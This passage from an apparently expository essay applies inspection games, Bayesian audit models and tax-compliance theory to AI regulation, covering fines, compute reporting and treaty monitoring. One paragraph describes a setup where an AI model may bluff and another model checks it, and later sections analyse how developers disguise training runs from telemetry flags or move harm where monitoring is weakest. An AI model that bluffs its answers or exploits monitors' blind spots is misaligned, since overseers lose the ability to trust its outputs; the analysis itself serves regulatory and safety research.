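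One premise of the paradox is that the fine is already large enough to deter a developer that is sure of an audit. In the example, this takes a fine above B/d = 25. Below that level the developer violates even when it is sure of an audit, which is why the first row of the table looks so different. Raising the fine from 20 to 30 cuts violations from 100 to 12.5 per cent. Legal caps may keep real fines in this lower range. At a detection probability of 0.8, the maximum European fine for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion deters, on its own, only violations that save less than €480 million, and California's much smaller maximum deters far less. A regulator in that position should worry that its fines are too small, and the paradox is not a reason to keep them small.

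The argument also depends on the regulator auditing less when the fine goes up. Many regulators have a fixed budget and staff, and would keep auditing at the same rate. If the regulator in the example still audited half of the time after the fine doubled, a violator would expect to lose 40 to save 20, so no developer would violate. This objection is stronger when the budget is small. If the staff can audit only 30 per cent of the time, a violator expects to lose 12 at a fine of 50, so every developer violates. At a fine of 100 it expects to lose 24, so none does. Von Stengel's inspector, who has a set number of visits to spread over time, is in a similar position. With one visit and two periods, doubling the penalty lowers the violating state's expected gain from 1/3 to 1/4.

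But a fixed budget only postpones the problem. An agency whose audits never find anything will have trouble defending its funding, so auditing may fall a few years after the fine goes up. To prevent this, the regulator would have to bind itself to an audit rate in advance, an arrangement game theorists call inspector leadership.

Another objection is that real regulators are never exactly indifferent. Officials have legal duties and careers, and a missed violation can end in a public scandal. A regulator that fears this behaves as though H were larger than 100, so violations fall below 12.5 per cent, but they still don't depend on the fine. They do depend on it if the regulator gains from collecting the fine, as the inspector does in *Inspection and crime prevention*. In the example, the violation probability then becomes c/(d(H + F)). It falls from 8.3 to 6.3 per cent when the fine doubles,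 while undetected violations happen to stay at 5 per cent. The paradox in its pure form thus applies to a regulator that cares about harm and cost and gains nothing from the penalty itself.

### Laboratory tests

The remaining premise is that both sides understand each other's incentives and have settled into equilibrium. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, tested it with 196 people at the University of Leipzig. Participants first earned money in a quiz, then played 30 rounds in changing groups of four, made up of two potential thieves and an inspector for each. A thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. An inspection cost the inspector 5 points and earned 10 if it uncovered a theft. The punishment for theft was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half, with the order reversed for half of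 the participants.

In equilibrium, people would have stolen 50 per cent of the time under both punishments, and inspections would have dropped from 83 to 20 per cent. The observed ranges cover the middle half of the rounds.

| | Theft | Inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction, low punishment | 50% | 83% |
| Observed, low punishment first | 54–66% | 48–56% |
| Observed, low punishment second | 64–72% | 54–64% |
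| Prediction, high punishment | 50% | 20% |
| Observed, high punishment first | 44–52% | 42–56% |
| Observed, high punishment second | 33–46% | 31–40% |

Inspectors inspected less often when the punishment went up, but the drop was much smaller than the theory predicts. Theft also fell, and by more than inspection did. In equilibrium, undetected theft should have risen from about 8 to 40 per cent of opportunities, but the midpoints of the observed ranges imply that it fell slightly, from 28 or 29 per cent to about 25.

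Rauhut and Junker then simulated the game with artificial players who knew nothing of their opponents' payoffs and learned only from experience. When these players always chose what looked best to them, theft and inspection swung widely but averaged out at the equilibrium. The simulation came closest to the human results when about half of the weight in each decision was random noise. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters because people are imperfect strategists. But fifteen rounds at each punishment level is a short time to learn, and a law firm advising a frontier developer presumably has more strategic skill than the Leipzig students in the experiment. A regulator and a developer may also meet only a few times, which would give both little experience to learn from.

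Fines also worked in an experiment by Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014), *Encouraging Compliance*, which compared fines for breaking a standard with bonuses for meeting it. This is weaker evidence against the paradox than it seems, because the theory predicts that fines deter violations and bonuses encourage them in this version of the game. *Bankers, beware*, a briefing by Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, reports that employers and workers jointly earned 19 per cent more with fines than with bonuses.

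In *Opening the Black Box*, Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026) tested whether enforcers monitor less when penalties rise. They put 675 people into groups of three, and each group played once. One member could take 1,500 points meant for the German Red Cross. Another, the enforcer, chose the chance of detection, from 25 to 85 per cent, and paid more for a higher chance. Depending on the group, a separate player, the enforcer or a random draw set the sanction, which ranged from 100 to 1,900 points.

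When a person had set the sanction, enforcers chose more detection at higher sanctions, the opposite of what the paradox requires. When the computer had drawn it, detection didn't vary with the sanction. There is little evidence on the highest sanction, which people chose in only four groups. Where one person set both the sanction and the detection level, the link may also just reflect how strict that person was in general. These enforcers earned nothing by catching anyone, so they were acting on principle and had no point at which they would be indifferent between more and less detection. Some officials may behave more like them than like the inspector in the inspection game.

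The potential takers saw the sanction but not the chance of detection. Taking fell as the sanction rose, even though on average they expected about the same chance of detection at every sanction level. About a third thought a higher sanction meant a higher chance of detection, and another third thought it meant a lower one. A regulator that raises its fines therefore cannot count on developers to infer that it will also audit more.

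High fines can also weaken enforcement by making officials reluctant to impose them. In a laboratory study, *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence*, Feess, Schramm and Wohlschlegel (2014) found that judges who saw only a noisy signal of guilt punished less often when the fine was large and the evidence uncertain. The running example leaves out false accusations, but an official who fears making one may hesitate to impose a fine of hundreds of millions on the basis of a disputed compute estimate.

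*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* sets up the same game between two AI models. One answers questions and may bluff, and the other decides whether to check the answer. In equilibrium, the penalty for bluffing affects only how often the second model checks, just as the fine affects only how often a regulator inspects. Training doesn't reliably bring the two models to that equilibrium, so the designers adjust the rewards as training proceeds, more often than a legislature could realistically revise its fines. With a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, these adjustments cut false answers on programming tasks by as much as 52 per cent.

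### When detection can come too late

In the running example, the regulator gains the full 100 whenever a violation is discovered. But an audit that exposes a dangerous model after its release may prevent only part of the harm. If late discovery prevented half of it, H would be 50 and the equilibrium probability of a violation would double to 25 per cent.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries, one six months behind the other, that agree to pause frontier AI development. Either could secretly resume, which Gan calls a breakout. Monitoring produces findings at random moments, at an average rate of m per month. A finding only helps if it arrives within the response window w, the time the other country has to restart its own programme before it loses its position. The chance of at least one finding in that window is 1 − e^(−mw).

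Let C be a country's payoff if both keep the agreement, T its payoff from a successful breakout and R its payoff if both race, which is also what follows when the other side discovers a breakout in time. A country keeps the agreement if

$$C\ \ge\ \left(1-e^{-mw}\right)R+e^{-mw}\,T\quad\Rightarrow\quad m\ \ge\ \frac{1}{w}\,\ln\frac{T-R}{C-R}$$

Gan sets C = 2.5, T = 3.2 and R = 1, so the logarithm is 0.383. With a window of 12 months, deterrence requires only 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average. At that rate, the chance of detecting a breakout in time is 32 per cent, so 68 per cent of breakouts would still succeed. Similarly, in the inspection game, an audit probability of 0.5 and a detection probability of 0.8 let 60 per cent of violations escape. In both models, the threat of detection only has to make cheating worse than complying on average.

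This protection is fragile if a government values a breakout more than its rival supposes. To let only 10 per cent of breakouts succeed, the countries would need about six times as much monitoring. Neither would accept that much, because cooperation is worth only C − R = 1.5 to each country, and monitoring that produces m findings a month costs each of them 27m. The most either would accept is therefore 0.056 findings a month, and even at that rate about half of all breakouts would succeed.

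The window also shrinks during the pause. Both countries keep adding chips, so a secret programme that starts later catches up faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader if it started when the pause began, 8.6 months if it started a year later and 5.7 months if it started two years later. Deterrence therefore requires more monitoring over time, and from month 18.9 that monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring would move this limit to month 31.8, while doubling it would rule out the agreement from the beginning. If the leader needed a month to restart, the limit would be month 14.8.

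Unlike the regulator in the inspection game, the two countries pay for monitoring before they decide whether to cheat, so neither can save money by skipping it. This is why the model has an equilibrium in which both comply for certain, though it also has one in which both race.

The dates deserve little weight, because Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration. With the much higher catastrophe risks of the scenario behind the model, the agreement holds only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather stay paused than respond to a breakout, so its threat to restart isn't credible. Gan also treats the follower catching up as a decisive loss for the leader, although in the same calibration a leader that waited out the full 36-month pause while the follower cheated from the start would still reach the most advanced stage first.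 The condition on m doesn't depend on these choices, and it applies to any inspector whose findings lose value with time.

### When worse compliance needs fewer inspections

The detection probability has so far been the same for every violation, but large violations are often easier to find. The audit game in *Governing AI Forgetting* shows how this difference can change the best number of inspections. Under laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that people ask to delete their data must also remove the data's influence from its trained models, and thorough removal makes a model less accurate.

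The company chooses how loosely to do this, on a scale ε that starts at zero for complete removal. The loss of accuracy is proportional to η²/ε, where η is the share of the training data that people want deleted. The auditor runs n tests. Each test misses the remaining traces with probability e^(−ε), so the chance that at least one test finds them is 1 − e^(−nε). The auditor keeps the fine F as revenue and pays k for each test. It adds tests until the next one would bring in no more than it costs, which gives

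$$n=\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{F\varepsilon}{k}$$

If the company removes the data almost completely, so that ε is below k/F, testing isn't worthwhile and the auditor runs no tests. As removal becomes less thorough, testing becomes worthwhile and the auditor runs more tests. Once ε passes 2.718 × k/F, each test is so likely to succeed that the auditor needs fewer of them.

Deletion requests affect how much the auditor tests by changing how thoroughly the company removes data. The more data the company has to remove, the more a thorough removal damages the model, so it removes the data more loosely. When the fine is high and requests are many, this looser removal takes ε past the turning point, and the auditor tests less as requests increase further. When the fine is low or requests are few, more requests lead to more testing.

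Testing declines only modestly after its peak. In a simulation with a fine of 30 and a cost of 1 per test, testing peaks when requests cover about 3.7 per cent of the data. At that point, the formula gives roughly 11 tests and a 63 per cent probability of detection. When requests cover 25 per cent of the data, the equations give just under 10 tests and a detection probability of about 79 per cent.

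Higher fines improve compliance in this game because the auditor keeps them, which makes testing more profitable. The gains shrink quickly as the fine grows, and *Governing AI Forgetting* gives this as a reason for the caps on fines in European and Chinese privacy law. It also notes that China has recently required less frequent audits, while the Netherlands and Sweden have increased theirs. The model would predict this difference if China has both higher fines and more deletion requests. This is weak support, because the volume of requests in China is expected rather than measured.

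The same logic applies to hidden training runs. In the 2023 chip-sampling calculation, a much larger hidden run took far fewer inspections to find. A regulator that inspects less may therefore be facing larger violations, so its inspection count alone is a poor measure of how strict it is. But a developer can do the same calculation, which gives it a reason to keep any hidden run small.

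## Perfect Bayesian equilibrium in a game of reports and audits

The inspection game covers developers that are still deciding whether to comply. If the training run is over, as in hidden history, the developer can choose only what to report. It reports either "compliant" or "violation". The regulator, whose prior probability of a violation is 0.2, reads the report and then decides whether to audit.

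The payoffs are those of the running example. A violator loses 20 if it confesses. If it hides, it loses 40 on average when the regulator audits and nothing otherwise. A compliant developer always tells the truth, because it loses nothing from an audit and would lose 20 by falsely confessing. The regulator never audits a confession, because the confession has already averted the harm. The two remaining unknowns are the probability h that a violator hides and the probability a that the regulator audits a report of compliance.

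### What the definition requires

When a report of compliance arrives, the regulator cannot tell whether a compliant or a violating developer sent it. Game theorists call such a group of indistinguishable situations an information set. A perfect Bayesian equilibrium (PBE) consists of a strategy for each player and a belief at each information set, which gives a probability to every situation in the set. It must satisfy two conditions:

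- Sequential rationality: at each of its information sets, a player's strategy is the best available, given its belief there and the other players' strategies.
- Bayesian beliefs: at every information set that the strategies reach with positive probability, the belief follows from those strategies by Bayes' rule.

In the example, the second condition fixes the regulator's probability of a violation after a report of compliance:

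$$\mu=\frac{p\,h}{p\,h+(1-p)}$$

The numerator is the probability that a developer violated the rules and hides it. The denominator adds the probability that a developer complied, because compliant developers send the same report.

A Nash equilibrium requires less, because a threat that is never triggered need not be one the regulator would carry out. Suppose the regulator threatens to audit every developer that confesses, which would cost the developer a further 30 in delays. A confession then costs 50 and hiding costs at most 40, so every violator hides. The regulator audits every report of compliance, since one in five is false, and never has to act on its threat. Neither side can gain by changing its strategy, so this is a Nash equilibrium. It is not a PBE, because if a confession did arrive, an audit would cost the regulator 10 and avert nothing, whatever it believed about the sender.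 In *Tax Compliance*, a survey of the field, Andreoni, Erard and Feinstein (1998) reject an early audit model by Joseph Greenberg on similar grounds. In that model, the tax authority deters cheating by threatening to audit certain taxpayers even when they report honestly, which it would have no reason to do.

Games in which both sides move at once do not need this extra condition. *Governing AI Forgetting* uses a Nash equilibrium because neither the company nor the auditor sees the other's move.

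Versions of PBE differ in which beliefs they allow at information sets that the strategies never reach, where Bayes' rule does not determine beliefs. Watson (2025), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, complains that many applied papers do not specify which version they use. The weakest version permits any belief there. A stricter one, which Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole proposed in 1991, lets a player's action change beliefs only about that player, and applies Bayes' rule again as soon as possible after an unexpected move. At p = 0.2 the choice of version makes no difference, because the regulator receives both reports with positive probability.

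### Solving the example

Both players have the same thresholds as in the inspection game. The regulator audits a report of compliance if μ is above c/(dH) = 0.125, and a violator hides if a is below 0.5. Each player is indifferent at its threshold.

In a separating equilibrium, the two types would send different reports. If every violator confessed, a report of compliance would prove that the developer had complied, and the regulator would have no reason to audit it. But a violator could then falsely report compliance without risk and save 20. Full separation therefore fails unless the regulator can commit in advance to audits that it will later have no reason to carry out.

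In a pooling equilibrium, both types would report compliance, so μ would stay at 0.2. Since this is above 0.125, the regulator would audit every report. A violator would then lose 40 by hiding but only 20 by confessing, so it would confess, and pooling fails too.

What remains is a semi-separating equilibrium, in which violators sometimes confess and sometimes hide. A violator randomises only if it is indifferent, which requires a = 0.5. The regulator randomises only if μ = 0.125, so

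$$\frac{0.2\,h}{0.2\,h+0.8}=\frac18\quad\Rightarrow\quad h=\frac47\approx 0.57$$

Among 35 developers, for example, on average 28 comply, 3 violate and confess, and 4 violate and hide it. The regulator therefore receives 32 reports of compliance, one in eight of them false. It audits 16 of these, including 2 that conceal a violation. With a detection probability of 0.8, it exposes 1.6 of the 4 hidden violations and misses the other 2.4. Nine audits in ten find nothing, even though both sides are acting optimally.

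The reports help the regulator even though most violators lie. Its expected loss from harm and audit costs is 11.4 per developer. Without reports, its best option would be to audit everyone, for a loss of 14. If all violators confessed, its loss would be zero. Only the regulator would be better off in that case, because violators lose 20 on average whether they confess or hide, and compliant developers lose nothing.

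*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) applies the violator's side of this calculation to an AI trading agent that makes checkable claims to a risk manager. Ignoring the cost of writing the claims, misreporting has no expected benefit once the detection probability times the sum of the gain and the penalty is at least as large as the gain. A violator in the running example gains 20 by hiding successfully and loses 30 more than a confessor if an audit exposes it, so the detection probability must be at least 0.4, which again means an audit rate of at least 0.5. But Bańka and Chudziak set the audit rate themselves and do not ask whether the risk manager would want to audit that often. They say their model is not a full equilibrium analysis.

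### When the prior is low

For any prior, the condition μ = c/(dH) gives

$$h=\frac{c\,(1-p)}{p\,(dH-c)}=\frac{1-p}{7p}$$

This reaches 1 at p = 0.125. Below that prior, the regulator would not audit a report of compliance even if it knew that every violator was hiding. There is then a pooling equilibrium in which all developers report compliance, the regulator audits none of them, and no violator has a reason to confess.

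| Prior | Violators who hide | Audits of "compliant" reports | Undetected violations, share of all developers | Regulator's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 0% | 5% | 5 |
| 10% | 100% | 0% | 10% | 10 |
| 20% | 57% | 50% | 6.9% | 11.4 |
| 40% | 21% | 50% | 5.1% | 8.6 |

Undetected violations peak just below the threshold, at almost 12.5 per cent of all developers. A regulator that thinks violations are common ends up with fewer undetected ones. With a higher prior, a given rate of hiding would make more reports false, so violators have to hide less often, and confess more often, to keep the regulator indifferent. The extra confessions also reduce the regulator's loss, but only because a confession in the example averts all of the harm. If the developer had already released the model, a confession might avert much less, and a high prior would again be bad for the regulator.

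### Adding a flag

Now suppose the regulator can see a flag, such as a power anomaly, before it decides whether to audit. The flag appears for 90 per cent of violators and 5 per cent of compliant developers (both rates are invented). The developer cannot affect the flag and, when writing the report, does not know whether the flag has appeared.

If there is no flag, the regulator does not audit. Even if every violator hid, the probability of a violation after an unflagged report of compliance would be only 2.6 per cent. If there is a flag, the likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.05 = 18 multiplies the odds of a violation. The regulator is indifferent at a probability of 0.125, which is odds of 1 to 7, so

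$$\frac{0.2\,h\times 0.9}{0.8\times 0.05}=\frac17\quad\Rightarrow\quad h=\frac{2}{63}\approx 0.03$$

For the violator to be indifferent, the expected loss from hiding must still be 20. With $a_F$ as the probability that the regulator audits a flagged report,

$$0.9\times a_F\times 40=20\quad\Rightarrow\quad a_F=\frac59$$

The flag reduces hiding from 57 to about 3 per cent, even though a violator that hides is no more likely to be audited than before. Such a violator is flagged nine times in ten, and the regulator audits five in nine flagged reports, so the chance of an audit is still 50 per cent. But the regulator now audits only 2.8 per cent of compliant developers, down from 50 per cent. Auditing half of all reports without a flag is worthwhile only if one in eight is false, whereas with the flag only the flagged reports need to be false that often, which takes one-eighteenth as much hiding.

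The flag cuts the regulator's expected loss from 11.4 to 0.6, but it doesn't raise the success rate of audits. In equilibrium, one flagged report in eight is false, so nine audits in ten still find nothing. An observer who judged the flag only by that success rate would wrongly conclude that it was useless.

The flag also lets the regulator act at much lower priors. Violators can hide safely whenever p is below 12.5 per cent without the flag, but only below about 0.8 per cent with it. *Audit the Auditors* (2026), a PBE model of financial auditing, contains a related effect. A stakeholder who reads the audit report also has a private signal, and the auditor works harder because it knows how informative that signal is. As with the flag, much of the benefit comes from what people do before anyone sees the signal.

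Tax agencies have used flags for decades. Andreoni and colleagues describe how the IRS scored each return for the likelihood of irregularities and used the score to help select slightly over half of its audits. Around 1990, an ordinary audit led to more than $5,500 in additional assessments, compared with $289 for an audit of a randomly selected return. The gap is similar in the example, where 12.5 per cent of flagged reports of compliance are false, but only 0.8 per cent of all such reports are.

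### When developers can influence the flag

Those results depend on the developer being unable to see or change the flag. Suppose first that it can see the flag before it reports, perhaps because it reads the same power meter. An unflagged violator then knows that the regulator will not audit, so it always hides. Flagged violators still hide only 2/63 of the time, but the share of all violators that hide rises from 3 to 13 per cent. This gives the regulator a reason to keep its flags secret, as the IRS did with the formula behind its scores.

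A developer might also be able to disguise its violation. Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry classifier caught as little as 43 per cent of some kinds of disguised training. If violators can lower the flag rate from 90 to 43 per cent without any loss to themselves, and the regulator audits only flagged reports, a violator that falsely reports compliance expects to lose 0.43 × 40 = 17.2, which is less than the burden of a confession. The regulator therefore has to audit some unflagged reports as well, which is worthwhile only if enough of them are false. Because the absence of a flag is still some evidence of compliance, violators must report falsely very often for this to be the case. In equilibrium, they do so 20 times out of 21, and the regulator audits all flagged reports of compliance and about 12 per cent of unflagged ones.

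| | No flag | Flag | Flag that the developer sees first | Flag with free disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violators who hide | 57% | 3% | 13% | 95% |
| Audits, share of all developers | 46% | 2.5% | 2.3% | 23% |
| Undetected violations, share of all developers | 6.9% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 11% |
| Regulator's expected loss | 11.4 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 13.7 |

The regulator is worse off with the weak flag than with no flag. It would do better if it could commit to ignoring the flag, but violators know that ignoring it is not optimal once the regulator has received a report.

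Even a modest cost of disguise changes the outcome. If the disguise costs the violator at least 2.8, the regulator can audit enough of the flagged reports to make violators indifferent between hiding and confessing, and hiding drops to about 7 per cent. Above 10.4, no violator uses the disguise and the original solution returns. For a regulator choosing what to monitor, the cost of fooling a sensor may therefore matter more than the sensor's accuracy against developers who aren't trying to fool it.

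A developer can also shift to violations that the flag does not cover. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (2026) models an auditor that monitors several statistics about an AI system, with noise added to protect privacy. The developer knows the auditor's plan and reduces harm mainly where the auditor is most likely to notice it, so the remaining harm is concentrated where monitoring is weakest. Unlike the regulator here, that auditor commits to its plan first, but the same incentive applies to training runs. A developer short of time might skip a safety test, which a power meter cannot detect, instead of hiding a training run.

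### The tax compliance game

The solution without a flag has the same structure as the tax compliance game of Graetz and colleagues, in which a taxpayer has high or low income and reports one or the other. A report of low income corresponds to a report of compliance, since it is true for some senders and a profitable lie for others. The IRS never audits a report of high income, just as the regulator never audits a confession.

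Let q be the probability of a high income, T_H and T_L the taxes on high and low incomes, F the fine on top of the unpaid tax, and s the share of taxpayers who act strategically. The others always report truthfully. The probability that a strategic taxpayer with a high income reports a low one is

$$h=\frac{(1-q)\,c}{s\,q\,(T_H+F-T_L-c)}$$

With s = 1, this is the formula for the running example, except that the money an audit recovers replaces dH, the harm an audit averts. If the formula gives more than 1, all strategic taxpayers with high incomes lie and the IRS audits nobody, as in the pooling equilibrium at low priors.

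Higher fines reduce lying in the tax game because the IRS counts fines as revenue. In the running example, where the regulator cares about harm rather than money, they affect only the audit rate. Graetz and colleagues show that fines would affect only the audit rate in their game too if the IRS cared only about uncovering income. A higher tax on high incomes also reduces lying. It increases the reward for a successful lie, but it increases what the IRS recovers from an audit as well, and the second effect is stronger. A higher burden on the developer would not increase what the regulator gains from an audit, so it would only raise the audit rate.

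In both games, as in the inspection game, when audits become more expensive, more violations go unreported or uncorrected, while the audit rate stays the same. This produces more reports of compliance, so the regulator carries out more audits in total. If c rises from 10 to 15 in the example, hiding rises from 57 to 92 per cent and the number of audits rises by about 8 per cent. If c is above 16, the regulator stops auditing.

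Audits may also impose costs on developers, such as lost staff time. Graetz and colleagues find that these costs lower the audit rate but leave lying unchanged. If an audit cost each audited developer a further 5, compliant or not, the regulator would need to audit only 44 per cent of reports of compliance to keep violators indifferent. Compliant developers would then bear some of the cost of deterrence, losing 2.2 each on average.

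As in the inspection game, a limit on the number of audits can undo the equilibrium. If the regulator can audit fewer than half of the reports of compliance, every violator hides. Each developer that switches from a confession to a report of compliance also lowers the chance that any other such report is audited, which makes hiding safer for the rest. Graetz and colleagues call this congestion. A good flag greatly reduces the problem. With enough staff to audit 12 per cent of all developers, the regulator in the example could audit five in nine flagged reports even if every violator hid.

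The simple game describes American taxpayers badly. With a fine of 20 per cent of the unpaid tax, the usual civil penalty, the formula for risk-neutral taxpayers implies that the IRS must audit 83 per cent of low reports to prevent universal lying. At the 75 per cent penalty for fraud, it would need to audit 57 per cent. In 1990 the IRS audited 0.8 per cent of all returns, yet according to Andreoni and colleagues only about 17 per cent of the tax due went unpaid.

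Flags explain part of this, because employers and banks report about three-quarters of income directly to the IRS, which makes it hard to hide. But the IRS estimates that taxpayers reported 91.7 per cent of their income for 1992, so they must have declared at least two-thirds of the income that nobody else reported. Risk aversion seems unlikely to explain the rest. *Honesty in a Signaling Model of Tax Evasion* (Pruzhansky, 2004) cites a Swiss study in which taxpayers would need a risk aversion of 30.8 to account for their compliance, while other research puts the usual figure between 1 and 2.

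The equilibrium also depends on strong assumptions about both sides. Andreoni and colleagues doubt that a tax agency is ever exactly indifferent between auditing and not auditing, or that taxpayers know the audit rule, which the agency takes care to hide. The regulator does not need to be indifferent if the cost of an audit varies from case to case and the developer cannot observe it. The regulator can then audit whenever the cost is low, which looks random to the developer. Frontier developers may know the audit rule better than taxpayers do, because they can hire people who used to work for the regulator. But with so few developers and past audits, even these hires would have little evidence about the rule.

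### Developers that are always honest

Some developers might confess whatever the incentives, because their managers are principled or expect an employee to report the violation anyway. Let s now be the share of violators that act strategically. The condition μ = 0.125 fixes the total amount of hiding, so if fewer violators are willing to hide, each of them hides more often. With s = 0.8, strategic violators hide 5/7 of the time instead of 4/7, and the share of all violations that are hidden stays at 4/7. Reinganum and Wilde (1983) found that these two effects, fewer strategic players and more hiding by each, cancel exactly in *An Equilibrium Model of Tax Compliance with a Bayesian Auditor*, an early version of the tax game. Graetz and colleagues call the result provocative and warn against basing policy on it.

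The cancellation stops when s falls below 4/7. Suppose half of all violators always confess. Even if the other half always hide, only one in nine reports of compliance is false, so the regulator no longer audits. Undetected violators then make up 10 per cent of all developers, compared with 6.9 per cent when every violator is strategic, because those who hide no longer risk an audit. The share falls below 6.9 per cent only when more than about two-thirds of violators are honest. The regulator still benefits overall, because it saves the cost of the audits.

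Pruzhansky treats honesty as a matter of degree. Every taxpayer gets a moral reward for telling the truth but will cheat if the tax saved exceeds it. In the running example, a reward of 5 for confessing would reduce the net loss from confessing to 15. The regulator would then audit 37.5 per cent of reports of compliance, and violators would hide as often as before. A reward above 20 would produce the separation that no fine can, however large. All violators would confess, and the regulator would never need to audit.

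A regulator can reduce the burden of admitting a violation, for example by promising quick decisions to developers that come forward, even though it cannot make them value honesty. Cutting the burden from 20 to 15 has the same effect on a violator as a moral reward of 5. To produce full separation this way, the regulator would have to remove the entire burden, including the repairs that avert the harm.

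Developers that always tell the truth can also rule out strange equilibria. Suppose an audit lowers a compliant developer's payoff by 25, more than confessing to a violation would. Pruzhansky finds that taxpayers in this position may overstate their income to avoid an audit. Developers may likewise reach an equilibrium in which all of them confess, even the compliant ones, because the regulator threatens to audit at least 80 per cent of reports of compliance. Since no developer reports compliance, the regulator never sees evidence against its suspicion of anyone who would. A few compliant developers that always tell the truth would eliminate this equilibrium, because they would send the only reports of compliance and the regulator would have no grounds for auditing them. Graetz and colleagues include such taxpayers in their game, which is why no taxpayer in it overstates income.

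Honest filers change little about the form of the equilibrium when only two reports are possible. *Honesty and Evasion in the Tax Compliance Game* (Erard and Feinstein, 1994) shows that they matter much more when income can take any value. In the standard equilibrium without honest filers, every taxpayer understates income by the same amount, so the agency can work out the true figure from the report and learns nothing from an audit. If some filers are honest, a given report may come from an honest taxpayer or from a richer one who is lying, and the agency has to audit to find out which.

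## Reporting training compute as a number

European rules require developers to report training compute as a number, so a developer that wants to hide part of a run can understate that number instead of denying a violation outright. *Equilibrium Verification and Reporting Policies in a Model of Tax Compliance* (Reinganum and Wilde, 1986) provides the standard model of such reports, in which a taxpayer can declare any income. When the model is applied to training runs, the developer's type is its true compute y, which can take any value within a range, and its report is a declared amount x.

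### When the burden rises smoothly

Let one unit of compute be 10^25 FLOP, and suppose for now that the burden of regulation is proportional to the declared amount. In the running example, the developer now loses 20 for each unit it declares and 50 for each hidden unit that an audit exposes, and exposing a hidden unit averts harm of 100. An audit still costs 10 and succeeds with probability 0.8. True compute is between 0.5 and 1.5 units, and both sides know this range.

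In a separating equilibrium each type declares a different amount, so the regulator can work back from the report to the true figure. Below the highest report, it must still audit at random, for the same reason as in the two-report game: developers with much larger runs would send any report that it never audited, and nobody would hide behind one that it always audited. The regulator is indifferent about auditing when the harm it expects to avert equals the cost:

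$$dH(y-x)=c\quad\Rightarrow\quad y-x=\frac{c}{dH}=\frac{10}{80}=0.125$$

Every developer therefore hides 0.125 units, or 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP, however large its run.

The audit probability a(x) has to make this the developer's best choice. A developer that declares x expects to lose

$$Bx+a(x)\,dF\,(y-x)=20x+40\,a(x)\,(y-x)$$

Declaring a little more adds to the burden, but it leaves less to be fined and lowers the chance of an audit. At the best report these effects cancel:

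$$20-40\,a(x)+40\,a'(x)\,(y-x)=0$$

Kotsogiannis and Serfes (2015), in *Optimal Performance Reward, Tax Compliance and Enforcement*, obtain the same condition for taxpayers. With y − x = 0.125, it becomes the differential equation

$$a'(x)=8\,\bigl(a(x)-0.5\bigr)$$

The boundary condition comes from the largest run. A developer with 1.5 units declares 1.375. Nobody who declares more than that can be hiding as much as 0.125 units, so the regulator never audits higher reports. If it audited a report of 1.375 with any positive probability, the largest developer would declare a tiny amount more and escape. Hence a(1.375) = 0, and the solution is

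$$a(x)=0.5\left(1-e^{-8(1.375-x)}\right)$$

| True compute | Declared compute | Audit probability | Developer's gain over honest reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 50% | almost 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.875 | 49% | 0.05 |
| 1.25 | 1.125 | 43% | 0.34 |
| 1.4 | 1.275 | 28% | 1.12 |
| 1.5 | 1.375 | 0% | 2.5 |

The audit rate stays close to the 50 per cent of the two-report game for most of the range, then drops steeply, and the largest developers keep nearly all of the gains from hiding. Tax economists call this a regressive bias. Caballé and Panadés (2002) note in *Uncertainty and Taxpayer Compliance* that the standard model always makes the effective tax system more regressive than the statutory one. The bias is awkward for AI because a regulator presumably worries most about the largest runs. However, a gain of 2.5 is small next to the burden of 30 that the largest developer would bear if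 it reported honestly.

The solution does not depend on the regulator's prior, just as Kotsogiannis and Serfes stress that their reporting rule does not depend on how incomes are distributed. This helps a regulator that has a handful of developers and no reliable prior, but the regulator still has to know the most compute that any run could have used. Suppose it believes that no run exceeds 1.5 units, but one developer has secretly used 2. That developer's best report is 1.375, which hides 0.625 units with no risk of an audit. Frontier compute is growing about fivefold a year, so last year's maximum is a poor guide to this year's.

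### When audits vary in effort

The equal gap for every developer depends on each audit costing the same. *Sequential Equilibrium Detection and Reporting Policies in a Model of Tax Evasion* (Reinganum and Wilde, 1984), an earlier version of their work, lets the tax agency choose how much effort to put into verification. In that model, taxpayers with higher true incomes under-report less.

The example gives the same result if the regulator can choose any audit intensity a between 0 and 1 at a cost of 10a². Its best choice is a = 4(y − x), so a light audit makes sense only if the developer is hiding little. Developers with small runs hide almost 0.125 units and face an audit intensity of nearly 50 per cent, while the developer with the largest run hides 0.0625 units and faces 25 per cent. The gaps between true and reported figures can be far bigger when enforcement is weak. In a numerical example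 by Kotsogiannis and Serfes, a taxpayer with an income of 77.9 declares nothing and one with an income of 100 declares 48.8.

Reinganum and Wilde also compare classes of taxpayers that the agency can tell apart. Classes with better opportunities for high income under-report more, and the agency puts more effort into investigating them. The counterpart for AI would be a developer known to own a large cluster, whose declared figure deserves more suspicion than the same figure from a developer with much less hardware. Even with a fixed audit cost, if the developer's largest possible run were 2 units instead of 1.5, a declaration of 1.275 would call for an audit rate of almost 50 per cent instead of 28.

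### Why audit a figure that the regulator can infer?

A regulator that receives a declaration of 0.875 knows, in equilibrium, that the true figure is 1.0, but it still audits about half the time. The audit can provide the proof needed to fine the developer or require more safety work, even though it adds no new information about the size of the run. Kotsogiannis and Serfes make this distinction for taxes, where the inspector can infer the true income perfectly but must still exert effort to verify it.

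The inference also depends on the audits. Without them, developers would declare as little as possible, and a declaration of 0.875 would no longer imply true compute of 1.0. The regulator also can't fix the underreporting by adding 0.125 to every declaration. Developers would anticipate the correction and declare 0.125 less, so the total gap would grow to 0.25 and the corrected figure would still be 0.125 too low.

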